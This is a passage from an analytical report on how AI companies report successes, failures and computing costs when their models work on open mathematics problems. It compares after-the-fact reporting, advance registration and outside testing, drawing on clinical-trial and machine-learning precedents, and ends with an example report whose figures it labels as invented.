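| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Said it was important to continue | No |
| Search the literature and cite related ideas | Promised better citations in future releases | Unclear |
| Write each proof in the style of an ordinary paper | Released 722 manuscripts, at least one of them very hard to read | Partly |
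| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives | No |
| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" | No |
| Publish the prompts for each result | Published them for ten of the 372 | Mostly not |
| Summarise the reasoning for each result | Published summaries for ten of the 372 | Mostly not |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Announced an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, with no price | Partly |
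| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Had published complete Lean certificates for 42% by 10 October, with more to follow | Partly |
| Explain how AI came to be used on each problem, and how the company chose the problems | Gave no explanation in its announcement | No |
| Say how many comparable problems the models failed to solve | Gave the number of problems tried, about 4,000, without rating their difficulty | Mostly |
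| Fund human understanding, and let independent institutions decide how to spend the money | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes | Partly |

OpenAI came closest to full compliance on the count of failures, which it had left out in August. It did worst on the details of individual results. Its announcement does not mention prompts, so the table relies on Leech and colleagues for those.

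OpenAI could have made those ten much more useful, with no extra work, by drawing them at random. If none of ten randomly chosen prompts had contained mathematical hints, readers could have concluded with the usual 95% confidence that at most about 26% of all the prompts did. Readers can't draw that conclusion from ten results that the company picked itself.

A company that publishes papers in a repository it controls can later revise its statistics or remove an embarrassing paper. OpenAI's record of corrections and GitHub's stored versions offer some protection, but the owner of a GitHub repository can delete it or rewrite its history. AGMAI recommends repositories that give each paper a permanent identifier and record every change, which would preserve the original figures.

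According to The Express Tribune, AGMAI called the release "an important event for mathematics" but stressed that giving advice did not mean endorsing the results.

### Objections to the practice itself

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) rejected the release altogether the next day. It said that mathematicians had not asked for the work and that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's central premise, that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. AHM called the release of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

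Better reporting would not answer this objection. AHM would presumably object just as strongly to a model that solved 90% of the problems it tried, even with a complete record of its failures on the other 10%. AHM also complained that OpenAI claimed to derive its legitimacy from AGMAI. Any reporting rules carry this risk, because a company that follows some of them can appear to have the approval of the people who wrote them.

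AHM also denies that the release advances mathematics. That claim is hard to accept for the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which experts had worked through within two weeks. It is more plausible for the many papers that nobody yet understood, at least for readers who share AHM's view that mathematics is about human understanding.

If companies stopped testing unreleased models on advanced problems, success rates would be easier to check, because anyone with enough money could run a released model on the same problems and count the failures. But many of those failures would still go unreported. The request to stop this testing also conflicts with OpenAI's view that it must keep evaluating internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for the field.

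Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at a Harvard summit on 22–23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends sustained partnerships between universities, companies and government agencies. None of its ten main recommendations mentions computing costs or failed attempts.

The report could still encourage people to record failures, because much of it is about how mathematicians get credit. The participants want universities to reward "meaningful partial progress" and the creation of resources for the community, and to give less weight to being the first to prove something. A mathematician now gains almost nothing by keeping a careful public log of problems that AI systems failed to solve. A hiring committee that followed the report might count the log as a contribution.

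### What has worked in other fields

Medical researchers have decades of experience with unreported failures. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues could measure the problem because drug companies had registered 74 trials with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 51% of them positive, but 94% of the trials in the published literature appeared positive. Most of the trials with unfavourable results had never appeared in a journal, and others had appeared with a favourable interpretation.

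Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless its organisers registered it before enrolling the first patient. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked for the effect of registration in 55 large trials funded by the US heart, lung and blood institute. Registration became standard for these trials in 2000. Of the 30 published before then, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things also changed over the period, including the standard treatments patients received.

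Registration doesn't work well unless somebody enforces it. US law requires many clinical trials to post their results within a year of finishing. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that 41% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline and 64% had posted results, on time or late. The government could fine the organisers but had not yet done so. Researchers also depart from their registered plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre and colleagues, 2019) compared 67 published trials with their plans and found discrepancies serious enough to need a letter to the journal in 58 of them.

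Psychologists have tried a stricter version, the registered report. Before the researchers collect any data, a journal reviews the study's plan and agrees to publish the result, whatever it is. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Part of the gap may come from the choice of topics, because many registered reports repeated earlier studies that researchers had reason to doubt.

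NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist. Under its guidelines, they should disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the experiments in the paper, for example on preliminary or failed experiments. This is close to what readers need from AI companies, but authors may answer "no" to a checklist question and still have their papers accepted.

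Checklists can change what researchers publish. In 2019, NeurIPS introduced an early checklist and a policy encouraging authors to share their code. Joelle Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019. However, it is easier to check whether a paper includes code than whether it reports failed experiments honestly.

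#### Reporting results at every budget

Jesse Dodge and colleagues (2019) addressed a closely related problem in *Show Your Work*. Researchers usually train a model many times with different settings and report the best score, which tends to rise with the number of settings they try. Dodge and colleagues proposed that researchers report the expected best score for every number of trials up to the number they ran. If F(v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and F⁻(v) is the share that scored less than v, then

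expected best score after n trials = sum over all observed scores v of v × [F(v)^n − F⁻(v)^n]

The bracketed term is the chance that the best of n trials scores exactly v. For an open problem, a failure scores 0 and a success scores 1, so the formula reduces to the simple estimate of pass@k described earlier.

Dodge and colleagues also showed that which of two models performs better can depend on how much computing each receives. An AI company could show how its success rate on open problems depends on spending, without extra runs, by recording how much it had spent on each problem when it found the solution and publishing the share solved after $10, $100 and $1,000 of spending per problem. A buyer with $100 to spend on a problem would learn much more from these figures than from a single success rate at the highest budget.

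### Three ways to count failures

These experiences suggest three possible reporting rules for AI work on open problems. A company can report every attempt afterwards, register its plan in advance, or let outsiders test its model on a fixed list of problems.

| | Reporting afterwards | Advance registration | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main distortion it removes | Failures missing from the announcement | Changing the list, budget or rules after seeing the results | The company's control over what readers learn |
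| Main cost | Keeping complete records | Less freedom to change plans | Computing, referees and access to the model |
| Easiest way to cheat | Leave out some failures | Run the problems secretly first | Enter many versions, or train on the problems |

#### Reporting afterwards

This is the cheapest design, since companies already count tokens to charge for them, but readers have to trust the count. An auditor could reduce that problem by drawing runs at random from the company's computing logs and checking that each one appears in the report. If the company had left out 20% of its runs, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them 99% of the time. If it had left out only 5%, the auditor would need to check about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of finding one. The method fails if the company can edit its logs.

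Companies can also change a success rate by splitting or merging attempts. Neither changes total spending, so a rule that requires companies to report that total removes most of the benefit of doing so.

A company could make its progress look faster by including hopeless problems one year and dropping them the next. Those problems lower the first year's success rate, so the rate rises when they are dropped, even if the model is no better. Readers can catch this only if the company publishes the outcome for every problem by name.

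#### Advance registration

A company that registers its problems, budget and rules in advance can't quietly drop the problems its model fails to solve, or run extra attempts and present them as planned. It does lose some freedom. OpenAI made sensible use of its computing when it moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. Had it registered in advance, it could still have moved them, but it would have had to report the other five problems as abandoned.

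Companies may worry that a registered list would show rivals what to work on. They can keep the list private at first by publishing only its hash, a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the code, and changing one character of the file produces a different code. The company publishes the hash before it starts and the list afterwards, so anyone can check that they match. The file should include a long random number, since a rival could otherwise guess likely lists and test each one against the hash.

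Hashes create another way to cheat. A company could register 20 secret lists of 20 problems each, run its model on all of them, and reveal only the best result. A model with a 5% chance of solving each problem would solve one per list on average, but it would have about a 79% chance of solving three or more on at least one list. The company could then report a success rate of at least 15%. The registry should number every entry and require the company to publish every list by a set date.

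The most serious weakness of registration is that a company can run the problems before registering them. Drug companies would find this hard because a trial needs patients, doctors and hospitals, but an AI company can run 1,000 problems over a weekend without anyone outside knowing. If it solves 20, it can register those 20 along with 20 failures and report an honest-looking success rate of 50%. To prevent this, an outsider should draw the problems at random from a large public list after the company has stopped changing the model. The company might still have practised on the whole list, but it could no longer pick problems it knows the model can solve.

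#### Outside testing on fixed problems

An independent tester sees every failure and controls the budget and the amount of human help. This design removes more distortions than the other two, but it needs funding. Adamczewski and Bloom's test costs up to $20,400 per model at the intended budget. First Proof's second round needed thirty referees as well as computing. Fixed lists also go out of date as people and AI systems solve the problems on them.

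Companies can influence outside tests when the rules are loose, as OpenAI did by choosing its best answers to some problems in First Proof's first round. Even a second attempt can raise a score. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard problems (13%) in each of two runs. It solved partly different problems each time, so it solved eight (17%) in at least one run. A company that reported only the 17% should say that it allowed two attempts.

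A company may also have seen the problems its model is tested on. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI kept the other 20 private, which makes it possible to check whether access raised the score. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 private problems and three of the 28 that OpenAI could see, so there is no sign that it did.

Outsiders usually can't test unreleased models, which produced most of OpenAI's famous results in 2026. A recent AI safety arrangement may offer a solution. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of its models from inside the company. The arrangement has protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It doesn't cover mathematics, but a similar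 team could run a fixed list of open problems on an unreleased model and publish every outcome. AGMAI's request to stop testing such models on advanced problems would presumably apply to this too.

Outside testing is the best of the three designs for comparing models, but it can't replace reporting afterwards, because a test on Bloom's list doesn't show how many other problems a company tried before it announced a particular theorem. The most practical rule for announcements is therefore a full report afterwards, with total spending and a random audit. Advance registration is worth the extra trouble when a company wants to claim a success rate, since the choice of problems can change the rate greatly.

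### An example report

The information that readers need fits on one page. In this example, the company, the model and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company and model | Example AI, model EX-4; no changes to the model after 1 February |
| Selection rule | On 2 February, an outside mathematician drew 200 problems at random from 1,000 marked open on a public website |
| Registration | The company published the problems, budget and rules on 3 February and began on 4 February |
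| Attempts | 412: two at each problem as planned, and 12 unplanned attempts at four of them |
| Budget per attempt | $200 or 48 hours |
| Tokens | 2 billion input at $10 per million; 1 billion output at $50 per million |
| Computing cost | $70,000 |
| Human help during attempts | None in the planned attempts; a one-paragraph hint in each unplanned one |
| Human work afterwards | 500 hours of checking and literature searches at $100 an hour, or $50,000 |
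| Total cost | $120,000 |
| Problems fully solved | 12: ten in planned attempts and two more in unplanned ones |
| Success rate by problems | 5% as planned; 6% with the unplanned attempts |
| Cost per full solution | $10,000, or about $5,800 for computing alone |
| Earlier attempts at these problems | An unfinished version of EX-4 tried 40 of them in January for $6,000 and solved none; the totals above exclude this |

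A second table gives the outcomes. It counts each problem once, by its best result, and each attempt separately.

| Outcome | Problems | Attempts | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New full solution | 12 | 19 | $1,900 |
| New partial result | 9 | 13 | $2,200 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 6 | 10 | $700 |
| Correct, but answers a misstated problem | 5 | 8 | $400 |
| Wrong proof | 41 | 77 | $10,800 |
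| No answer when the budget ran out | 118 | 258 | $51,600 |
| Gave up early | 9 | 27 | $1,600 |
| Server crash, not counted as an attempt | – | – | $800 |
| Total | 200 | 412 | $70,000 |

A press release about the same work could truthfully announce twelve solutions and an average of $100 per successful attempt. The full report shows that each solution cost 100 times as much. Nearly three-quarters of the computing went to attempts that ran out of money before producing an answer. Only 19 of the 127 answers the model submitted were new full solutions, so anyone using it would need to budget for a lot of checking.

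Because an outsider drew the problems at random, readers can also use the planned result to estimate how EX-4 would do on the other 800 problems on the website. With two attempts at each and no hints, it should solve about 5% of them, or 40. Ten successes in 200 are consistent with a true rate of roughly 3% to 8%, so the actual number could be well above or below 40.
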